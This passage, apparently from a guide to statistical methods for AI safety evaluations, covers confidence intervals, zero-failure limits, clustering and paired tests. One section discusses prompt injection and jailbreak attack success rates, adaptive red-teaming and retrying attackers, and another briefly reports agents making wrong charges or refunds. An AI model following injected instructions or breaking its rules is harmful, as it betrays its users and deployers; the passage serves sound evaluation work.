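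Later simulations support this choice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tests methods on samples of 15 to 100 items. It recommends Wilson for a single pass-or-fail rate and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals. Anglin found that the normal approximation and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate methods in samples of 10 to 250.

Agent evaluations often have even smaller samples, because each run is expensive. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for agents that attempt each version of a task only a few times. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding on all of its first three, and the normal interval would then put its success rate at exactly 100%.

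Clopper–Pearson is better when a contract or safety threshold requires guaranteed coverage, while the Beta posterior suits a decision-maker who wants the probability that the true rate lies in a given range. The evaluator should choose the method before seeing the results, because picking the most favorable of several intervals defeats the purpose of reporting one.

### When no episode is unsafe

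Suppose the system has no unsafe episodes in 250. The normal approximation and the bootstrap both give an interval of 0% to 0%, but a limited test can't prove that the system is perfectly safe. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that such an interval is correct only if the true rate is exactly zero.

The question that the data can answer is how high the unsafe rate could be before a clean test became surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

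upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 250 episodes is unsafe, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate is 1.2%. A quick approximation for n episodes is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table gives a slightly higher limit of 1.5% because its interval is two-sided, with 2.5% at each end, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula. The one-sided limit makes sense when the evaluator planned to test only whether the rate is low enough. A report should state which limit it uses.

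At a failure rate of 1.2%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent episodes is 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70%. A team that ran the system 100 times a day could score perfectly on the 250-item test and still see failures on most days.

To show with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 episodes without a failure. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995, and below 0.01% about 30,000. One failure in 250 episodes raises the one-sided upper limit from 1.2% to 1.9%. If the developer then fixes that failure, bringing the limit back to 1.2% takes a clean run on 250 new items, because the developer has adjusted the system to the original ones.

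The limit also depends on the judge model, which may have missed unsafe episodes even though it flagged none. If the judge catches 85% of unsafe episodes, the limit rises from 1.2% to 1.2%/0.85, or about 1.4%, before allowing for uncertainty in the 85%.

Clean results on individual prompts are much weaker evidence. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three samples, but three clean samples are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on that prompt. Most of the failures came from a small set of prompts, so a system can have a low average failure rate and still fail often on a few prompts.

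### Attackers who adapt

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the one-sided upper limit on the attack success rate is 2.3%.

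That limit applies to attacks resembling the 129. Treating the items as a random sample is reasonable for ordinary users, whose requests do not depend on the system's weaknesses. An attacker looks for those weaknesses and uses the attack that works best, so the average over a fixed set may be a poor estimate of the attacker's success rate. For a system that withstood 6,000 attempts, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.05%, but Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, says that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

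*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much adapting attacks to a model can matter. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for this model on some of the user tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Testing the old attacks on more scenarios would only have narrowed the interval around 11%.

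The held-out tasks make the 81% more credible, because the red-teamers had not tuned the attack to them. An interval around it could account for variation in user tasks, but not for better attacks that nobody had yet found. A measured attack success rate is therefore best read as a lower estimate of what a capable attacker could achieve, even if its interval is narrow.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a later, broader test in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attack attempts against 13 frontier models. Every model was successfully attacked at least once, but attack success rates differed sharply between models, so the results still help a buyer choose between them. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A fixed set of attacks collected from older, weaker models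 may therefore make a newer model look safer than it is.

### Attackers who retry

Even an unsophisticated attacker can try again. If an attack on scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ each time, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ

At 1% per attempt, 90 attempts raise this to about 60%, a calculation that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use to explain why attack studies with different numbers of attempts are hard to compare. (A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.)

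Putting a system's average rate into this formula would be a mistake. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% chance on each attempt, the rate after 25 would have been almost 100%. The tasks evidently differed, with some attacks working almost every time and others rarely or never. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Without safeguards, an attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Success after many attempts therefore has to be measured in each setting rather than calculated from an average.

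Nguyen and colleagues show how misleading a measured rate of zero can be. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open-weight model, with no jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, their stricter judge found no unsafe replies, which gives a one-sided upper limit of 5.8% on the unsafe rate. When it answered each request 100 times, the judge found at least one unsafe reply to 25 of the 50 requests. The results are compatible because the upper limit applies to a single reply per request, not to 100.

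Some of those 25 may be false alarms, since the model's replies included incoherent and irrelevant text. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would flag at least one in a batch of 100 harmless replies about 63% of the time. Evaluators who allow many attempts therefore need to check the judge on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the worst reply.

Even if the attacker tries only once, a scaffold may give the same attack several chances within one episode by restarting failed workers or showing one poisoned document to several agents.

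### When attack success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared (conceptual coherence), and each must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They ask evaluators to write down a threat model that specifies what counts as a success, which harmful goals the test represents, and what the attacker knows and can do.

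Their main example is a published comparison in which one attack on Llama 2 succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first attack generated 392 replies to each request (8 under each of 49 settings) and submitted the highest-scoring one to the judge. The second submitted a single reply. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per reply would lead to success 98% of the time. Intervals around 89% and 31% would probably not overlap, but they would not account for the difference in the number of tries.

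Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone achieves. They sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unaltered requests at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best sophisticated attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. Different judges scored the two results, so the 5-point gap is not reliable, but the results suggest that researchers should credit a new attack's design only if the attack beats simple repetition.

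Those 160 requests also illustrate the second condition. One fairly harmless request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A system that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without doing anything unsafe. Judges cause a similar problem when they make errors at different rates for different systems, as in Fiedler's biology example.

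Studies differ even in the denominator they use. Nguyen and colleagues report the share of requests for which any reply succeeds, while *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports the share of replies that break the rules. If 50 requests each received 100 replies, and 25 of those requests received exactly one unsafe reply while the rest received none, the rate would be 50% by the first definition and 0.5% by the second. The MLCommons benchmark also reports the unsafe rate without any attack, so readers can separate the attack's effect from the system's ordinary failures.

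The measured success rate also depends on the attack's settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the combined coverage of all the tested versions of an attack was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the coverage of the best single version, because different versions worked on different prompts.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the attempt counts before the test and reporting the success rate at each count with an interval. At each count, the evaluator can score a scenario as 1 if any attempt so far has succeeded and 0 otherwise, then apply the Wilson formula. The sample size is the number of scenarios, not attempts. Testing 129 scenarios with 15 attempts each still gives n = 129, because attempts on the same scenario share its particular weaknesses.

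## Repeated runs and agents that influence one another

A results file with 1,000 rows may contain no more information than one with 100. Extra rows add little when they come from repeated runs of the same items or from agents that read one another's messages, because such rows tend to agree. An evaluator who applies the simple standard error formula to all the rows gets a confidence interval that is too narrow.

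### What another run of the same item adds

Suppose systems A and B each have a safe rate of 90%. A always fails on the same tenth of the items and never on the others, while B has a 10% chance of failing on each item. The two look the same after one pass through 250 items, with a standard error of 1.9 points for both. Running each item ten times gives 2,500 episodes per system. A gets the same verdict on an item every time, so the repeats add no information about other items and its standard error stays at 1.9 points. B fails on different items each time, so its 2,500 episodes are as informative as 2,500 new items and its standard error drops to 0.6 points.

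Real systems lie between A and B. The intraclass correlation, r, measures where:

r = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between runs of one item)

It is 1 for A and 0 for B. With K runs per item, the variance of the average score is the single-run variance multiplied by

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

In Miller's example of items whose difficulty is evenly spread, the variances are 1/12 and 1/6, so r is 1/3 and the multiplier is (1 + 2/K)/3. Compared with one run, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths, and the reduction can't exceed two-thirds however many runs are used.

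To get the standard error, the evaluator averages the K scores for each item and applies the usual formula to those averages, with n as the number of items. Miller warns against pooling all the answers instead. With 250 items and four runs each, pooling the 1,000 answers would shrink the 95% margin in this example from the correct 4.4 points to 3.1. With 100 runs each, it would shrink the margin from 3.6 points to 0.6. The mistake is easy to make. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) print a formula that divides by the total number of runs, but later explain that pooling individual runs would violate the independence assumption.

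They measured r for agents by running most of them 64 times per question on two tests. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests assistants that search and use tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. Five runs of one item are worth about 2.3 independent items when r is 0.30, but only 1.2 when it is 0.77. Miller's value of 1/3 is therefore near the low end of the measured range, where repetition helps most.

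For a fixed number of episodes, running new items reduces the standard error more than repeating old ones. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a budget of 400 episodes where the variance between items is five times the variance between runs. Running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 items 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 items once each gives a standard error 47% lower than running 100 items four times each. Repeats make sense when the evaluator has run out of items or wants to measure the system's consistency, and estimating r always requires a few.

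### Why a lower temperature does not help

Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove the variation between runs, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. On a true-or-false test, for example, the model's chance of a correct answer might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each item's chance becomes either 0 or 1. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is exactly as noisy as before, and repeated runs can no longer reduce the noise.

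Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score, which then no longer measures performance at the normal temperature. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, its expected score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on a code-reasoning test in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Most of the variation was between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and between items at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at zero. Scores at temperature zero still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points, because of rounding and the way servers batch requests.

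### How much agents vary between runs

Those figures come from 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs with automated tests. Bjarnason and colleagues tested each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who tests once before and once after a useless change could easily see a gain of 2 or 3 points.

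In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, while the standard error of a single run, including variation from the choice of tasks, is 2.1 points. Randomness between runs therefore accounts for roughly half the variance. The other half comes from the choice of tasks, and running the same 500 tasks ten times would not reduce it.

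The spread of a few total scores is a poor estimate of run-to-run noise. Wang recommends measuring how much the results for each item vary between runs, then averaging that variation over the items. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the per-item estimate. Evaluators should therefore keep the result of every run on every item.

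Small differences between runs grow as an agent works. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of a task often diverge within the first few per cent of the text and then follow different strategies. In an extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using business software, three runs of one task from the same starting state scored between 0 and 0.68.

The broadest evidence on consistency comes from Princeton. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises a study of 14 models with over 500 benchmark runs. The current version, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, covers 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted each task five times, on GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. If an agent passes a task in a share p of its runs,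 its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if it always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. (With only five runs the scale does not reach zero. A task that the agent passes half the time scores 0.2 on average.)

Consistency was low for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents gave different results when the researchers reworded the instructions. On the customer-service tasks, newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The study used one scaffold per benchmark and a judge model to find violations, so it offers little direct evidence about teams of agents.

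The Princeton researchers want reports to include the variance of each task's results across runs, because two systems with the same average may need different remedies. A developer can block the requests that always make system A fail, or retrain the system on them. System B has no fixed set of such requests, and a user who repeats any request often enough will eventually get an unsafe answer.

### What repeated runs leave out

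Repeating a run with the same configuration cannot show how much the score depends on the prompt wording or the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured these sources of variation together on 141 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Messing ran every combination of five prompt wordings, three temperatures and three judge models eight times on each prompt, for 50,760 calls. Disagreement between judges about which particular items were safe accounted for 44% of the variance, the largest share. Prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%, although the wordings differed only slightly.

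Messing projects that three prompts and three judges, with no repetition, would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. The full design would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost. Asking the same judge repeatedly is a poor substitute for adding judges. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

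Kaplan quotes an earlier estimate by Messing that standard errors in typical pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Messing's current version gives 53% to 70%, so the intervals should be about two to three times as wide. Collecting more items under one prompt and one judge makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around a value specific to that combination. In a test where judge models scored matches from Chatbot Arena, intervals based on one judge and one prompt did reasonably well with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, they contained the average over three judges and five prompts only 78% of the time.

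The choice of scaffold causes the same problem. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work on a command line, publishes intervals based only on reruns of its 89 tasks. For 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard, these intervals do not overlap. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between six scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Clustered standard errors

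Items often come in groups, such as questions about one passage or requests built from one template. Statisticians call each group a cluster. To allow for clusters, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from every score and adds up the results within each cluster c to get a total, D꜀. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends is then, apart from a negligible correction,

SE = √( sum of D꜀² over all clusters ) / n

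where n is still the number of scores. If scores in a cluster are unrelated, the positive and negative differences largely cancel and the result is close to the simple standard error. If they all agree, the differences add up, and each cluster counts as a single observation.

Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the simple one was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. Because variance is the square of the standard error, the questions gave only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H, where the correction made little difference.

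Templates can produce even stronger clustering. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule, and r within a rule is close to 0.9. Accounting for this clustering widens the margin from 1.2 to 7.5 points. Safety benchmarks that rephrase a few harmful requests many times can have the same problem, so Kaplan treats six paraphrases of a question as one unit.

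### Agents in the same episode

Agents in one episode form a cluster too. They work on the same item, usually run on the same model, and read one another's messages. If one agent makes a bad suggestion early, dozens of others may follow it. The independent unit is therefore the episode, or the whole network if the agents are connected in a network. Vaid's 12 networks of 256 agents thus provide 12 independent observations.

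This matters when the score counts agents or messages. A rule that gives each episode a single verdict already produces one row per episode.

The cost of clustering follows from the same algebra as for repeated runs. Let each episode have m agents, let v be the variance of one agent's score, and let r be the correlation between the scores of two agents in the same episode. The variance of the episode's average is

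(v / m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The second factor is the design effect, which Anglin traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The number of agents divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, which is the number of independent agents that would give the same precision.

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 episodes with 50 agents each and finds that 10% of the 1,000 agents behave unsafely. If the correlation between agents in the same episode is r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the effective sample size is 1,000/10.8, or about 93. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 93), which gives a 95% margin of error of 6.1 percentage points. Treating the agents as independent would give a margin of 1.9 points. The table shows how the margin depends on the correlation.

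| Correlation within an episode | Design effect | Effective number of agents | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.9 pp |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 290 | ±3.5 pp |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 93 | ±6.1 pp |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | ±9.4 pp |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | ±13.1 pp |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which few people would notice in the raw data, nearly doubles the margin of error. Larger teams barely increase the effective sample size. At r = 0.2, going from 50 to 1,000 agents in each of the 20 episodes would raise it only from 93 to just under 100, whereas running 40 episodes of 50 agents would raise it to 185.

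Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how alike agents become when up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer a question and then revise their answers over two rounds of debate. On a difficult set of word problems, 30 debating agents gave as much variety as 1.8 independent ones, compared with about 6 when the agents revised without seeing one another's answers. On hard multiple-choice questions the figure was 1.2, but the agents had agreed almost completely before the debate began. Sharing a model and a question can therefore make agents redundant even if they never communicate. This measure describes the variety of answers to one question, so it cannot be used directly as r for a safe rate.

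*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tests more directly whether conversation changes agents. Groups of eight identical agents discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted more than those of agents that received the same briefing but held no discussion, by about 0.9 points summed over five traits in each of two scenarios. However, agents that used the same number of calls to write alone also shifted by an extra 0.7 points, and the remaining difference of about 0.2 could be due to chance. Much of the effect may therefore come from producing a long text rather than from interacting with other agents. Zheng and colleagues' advice to count each interacting group as one replicate is still right, because agents that exchange messages can affect one another's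 scores whether or not their personalities drift.

Sometimes the episodes are not independent either. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports 468 runs of agent groups, but only three random seeds determined the agents' starting opinions and most of the networks connecting them. The paper therefore describes its tests as showing consistency across those conditions, not generalization beyond them. Episodes that share an item are also not independent. With 20 items, five episodes per item and 50 agents per episode, a claim about new items rests on 20 clusters, not on 100 episodes or 5,000 agents. Clustering by item already accounts for dependence within and between an item's episodes.

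### When there are only 20 episodes

A clustered standard error based on 20 episodes is itself uncertain. It depends on how much the results vary between episodes, and an estimate of that variation from 20 episodes is typically off by about 16% even when the results follow a bell curve, which results for unsafe behaviour rarely do. If unsafe behaviour spreads in two episodes and never starts in the other 18, the whole result depends on those two, and another 20 episodes might include none or five in which it spreads. In simulations with clustered items, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate too rarely when data were scarce.

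The simplest remedy, which avoids estimating r, is to reduce each episode to the share of its agents that were unsafe and use Student's t distribution, which accounts for uncertainty in the standard error. In the example, the 20 shares have a standard deviation of 13.9 points, so the standard error is 13.9/√20 = 3.1 points. For 20 episodes the t multiplier is 2.09 instead of 1.96, so the margin becomes 6.5 points. The t distribution does not correct for skewed data, so the report should also show the 20 shares.

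Another option is to put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula, which here gives 5.4% to 17.8%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from cluster to cluster.

If no agent is unsafe in any episode, all of these standard errors are zero. The evaluator can still calculate an upper limit on the proportion of episodes that contain an unsafe agent. With none in 20 episodes, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 14%. Treating all 1,000 agents as independent would give a limit of 0.3%, which is far too low if unsafe behaviour spreads once it starts.

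Running more episodes helps more than any formula, and evaluators who are not testing team size can use smaller teams so that they can run more episodes. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) repeated a simulated online forum 30 times with different seeds and computed t-based intervals over the 30 runs. Very few runs cannot support firm conclusions. For example, an exact permutation test compares two configurations by checking every way of dividing the runs between them. With three runs each, there are only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10, however large the difference.

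### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model handles items, episodes and agents together. NIST recommends one family of them, generalized linear mixed models. A simple version for agents' unsafe behaviour is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + u + w

where p is the chance that an agent is unsafe, a is the system's overall level, u is an adjustment for the item and w an adjustment for the episode. The logarithm on the left, called the logit, keeps p between 0 and 1. The model treats the values of u as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and those of w as draws from another. It estimates the width of each curve from the data, and those widths show how much items and episodes differ.

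NIST fitted such models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The fitted models gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals, but they required extra assumptions. They also estimated the difficulty of each question, which can help to find faulty ones.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a version from the UK AI Security Institute for agent evaluations with fewer than 20 results each. It is Bayesian, like the Beta interval for a single rate. Its main advantage for small samples is partial pooling, which uses data from the other groups to adjust each group's estimate. Suppose 2 of 10 episodes about fraud are unsafe, while the rate for other kinds of harm is near 10%. If those other kinds are similar enough to one another to count as 20 extra episodes at 10%, the estimate for fraud becomes (2 + 2)/(10 + 20), or 13%,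 instead of 20%.

Partial pooling improves estimates on average when the groups are similar. But if the system is especially weak on fraud, pooling pulls the fraud estimate towards those of the safer categories and makes the weakness look smaller. A safety report should therefore give the raw counts for each category next to the pooled estimates.

The models can mislead in other ways. One that includes items but not episodes repeats the original mistake, because after accounting for the item it treats agents in the same episode as independent. With only three or four episodes, the data hardly constrain the width of the episode curve, so the answer depends largely on the evaluator's prior assumptions. Refitting with different priors shows how strong this dependence is. If one system answers each item once, the data cannot separate difficult items from bad luck. Luettgau and colleagues also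 warn that checking the fit takes more work than running a t-test, because the algorithm may fail to settle on an answer.

Converting a directly into a percentage gives the unsafe rate for a typical item, which can be much lower than the average rate over all items. Suppose a is −4 and the item adjustments have a standard deviation of 2, with no differences between episodes. The typical item, with u = 0, has an unsafe rate of 1.8%, but the average over all items is 6.8%, because a few bad items raise the average much more than the good ones can lower it. A deployer who wants to know how often the system will fail needs the 6.8%, so the evaluator has to average the predicted rates over items.

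## Comparing two systems: paired differences, equivalence and sample size

To test whether a multi-agent system is less safe than the single model it uses, an evaluator should run both on the same items and analyse the difference item by item. Comparing only the two overall safe rates discards information and can hide a real fall in safety. This table gives invented results for 500 items, with each system run once per item.

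| | Multi-agent system safe | Multi-agent system unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model safe | 410 | 40 | 450 |
| Single model unsafe | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Total | 434 | 66 | 500 |

The safe rate falls 3.2 percentage points, from 90.0% to 86.8%. The entire drop comes from the 64 items on which the systems disagree. The multi-agent system lost 40 safe answers and gained 24, and (40 − 24)/500 is 3.2%.

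### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

The Wilson intervals are 87.1% to 92.3% for the single model and 83.6% to 89.5% for the multi-agent system. They overlap, and many readers would conclude that the systems are equally safe. But two systems can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. With the simple formula, the intervals separate only if the difference exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), which is 5.6 points here. That would be the right threshold if one score always came out too high when the other came out too low. In separate samples the errors are unrelated and partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is smaller:

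unpaired SE = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

The two standard errors are 1.34 and 1.51 points, so the standard error of the difference is 2.02 points. The 95% interval for the fall is 3.2 ± 4.0, or −0.8 to 7.2 points.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake of treating any difference larger than one system's margin of error as real. Wang points out that if both systems have the same margin, the unpaired difference must exceed √2 times that margin. The technical report for the Llama 3 models gives margins of about 7 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, so two models with that margin would have to differ by about 10 points.

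### The paired standard error

The unpaired formula suits systems that answered different items. When they answered the same ones, the evaluator can score each item +1 if only the single model was safe, −1 if only the multi-agent system was safe, and 0 if they agreed. Let b be the number of items lost (40), c the number gained (24) and n the total. The variance of these scores is their average square minus the square of their average, so

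paired SE = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

This gives a standard error of √((0.128 − 0.001)/500), or 1.59 points, and a 95% interval of 0.1 to 6.3. The interval now excludes zero, although the data are the same. An unusually hard set of items lowers both scores, and taking the difference removes much of that shared effect. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance whenever two systems tend to do poorly on the same items. Here the correlation between their scores is 0.38.

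Pairing also narrowed the interval in Gringras's data. The unpaired 95% interval for the change in the safe rate from direct calls to the ReAct loop is −1.7 to +0.2 points. Resampling whole items, which keeps the answers to each item together, gives the interval reported earlier, −1.2 to −0.2.

Pairing helps more when the two systems are more similar. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares models with compressed versions of themselves. In a typical case, with accuracy near 50% and disagreement on 10% of items, the unpaired standard error is about 2.2 times too large. In the worked example it is only 1.3 times too large. A scaffold probably changes more answers than compression does, so the benefit for multi-agent systems is likely to be closer to that in the worked example.

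Published totals are not enough to calculate a paired interval. Scores of 450 and 434 are compatible with anything from 16 to 116 disagreements. The interval would be 1.7 to 4.7 points with 16 disagreements and −1.0 to 7.4 points with 116. Evaluators therefore need to store each result with an item identifier that both systems share. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the outcomes of 5,000 test instances but did not link them across conditions, so it could not run a paired test.

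### The McNemar test

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the disagreements. If the two systems were equally safe, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In 64 tosses we expect 32 heads, with a standard deviation of 4, so 40 is two standard deviations too many. The test statistic is the square of that distance:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 16² / 64 = 4.0

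The p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the systems were equally safe, is 0.046. Other versions of the test give different p-values for the same table.

| Version | p-value |
|---|---|
| Original, using a normal approximation | 0.046 |
| Original with a continuity correction | 0.061 |
| Exact coin-toss probabilities, two-sided | 0.060 |
| Mid-p: the exact value minus the probability of the observed split | 0.046 |
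| Exact, one-sided (only a fall counts) | 0.030 |

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact test for fewer than 25 disagreements and the continuity correction otherwise, so it would give 0.061 here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared error rates and power in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and found that the mid-p and original versions do better than the exact two-sided test, which is too cautious. Kübler and colleagues prefer the exact one-sided version because they are looking only for deterioration. That reasoning also applies to a safety check, provided the evaluator chooses the version before seeing the results. If a result passes the usual 0.05 threshold under some versions but not others, it is at most moderate evidence of a fall.

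The scaffold did not cause all 40 lost items. Running the same system twice can also change some verdicts, and Kübler and colleagues saw many such changes between versions of a model that should have been equivalent. The evidence for a fall is the imbalance between 40 and 24, not the total of 64.

When the two systems disagree only a few times, the paired interval is as unreliable as the normal interval for a single rate with few failures. If they never disagree, the upper limit for zero failures can be used as a limit on the fall instead. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal-approximation intervals for paired differences were too narrow in small samples, and only Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage.

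### Several runs per item

The McNemar test requires one verdict per system on each item. If there are several runs, the evaluator can instead average each system's scores on an item and subtract one average from the other. For example, if the single model is safe in all four runs of an item and the multi-agent system is safe in three, the difference is 0.25. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of items.

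A permutation test, which Chandrahas also provides, avoids the normal approximation. It flips the sign of each item's difference at random, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with an average at least as far from zero as the observed average.

Entering every run into the McNemar test as a separate pair would overstate the evidence, because pairs from the same task are not independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applies the test to 500 pairs of runs from only 100 tasks, five per task, so it also reports how many tasks improved and how many got worse. For related items, such as several questions about one passage, the clustered formula from the previous section can also be applied to the differences.

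For K₁ runs of the single model and K₂ runs of the multi-agent system, Miller gives the variance of the average difference as

( ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂ ) / n

Here ω² measures how much the true difference varies between items, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much each system's score varies between runs of one item. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and the other two are each 1/6. With 198 items, running both systems ten times per item instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5.

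The two systems can have different numbers of runs. A multi-agent episode may cost many times as much as a single call. With Miller's values, running the single model ten times and the multi-agent system once cuts the variance by a third compared with running each once.

Wang measured the benefit of pairing on real tests. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a difference has to be about 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 with it, but only 2 to 4 when the evaluator also averages many runs. These figures come from tests of correctness, so the benefit for safety scores could be larger or smaller.

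### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

Suppose the evaluator had used only 50 items. The single model is safe on 45 and the multi-agent system on 43, with four items lost and two gained. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 13.5 points to a gain of 5.5. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.69, which a report might summarise as "no significant difference in safety". A test this small can detect only a very large fall, so a developer who wanted to report no significant difference could do so by testing fewer items.

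An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The evaluator first declares a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter, and then has to show that the true difference lies inside it. The standard method is TOST (two one-sided tests). One test checks whether the data rule out a fall as large as the margin, and the other checks for a gain that large. Each has a 5% error rate, so passing both is equivalent to having a 90% confidence interval entirely inside the margin.

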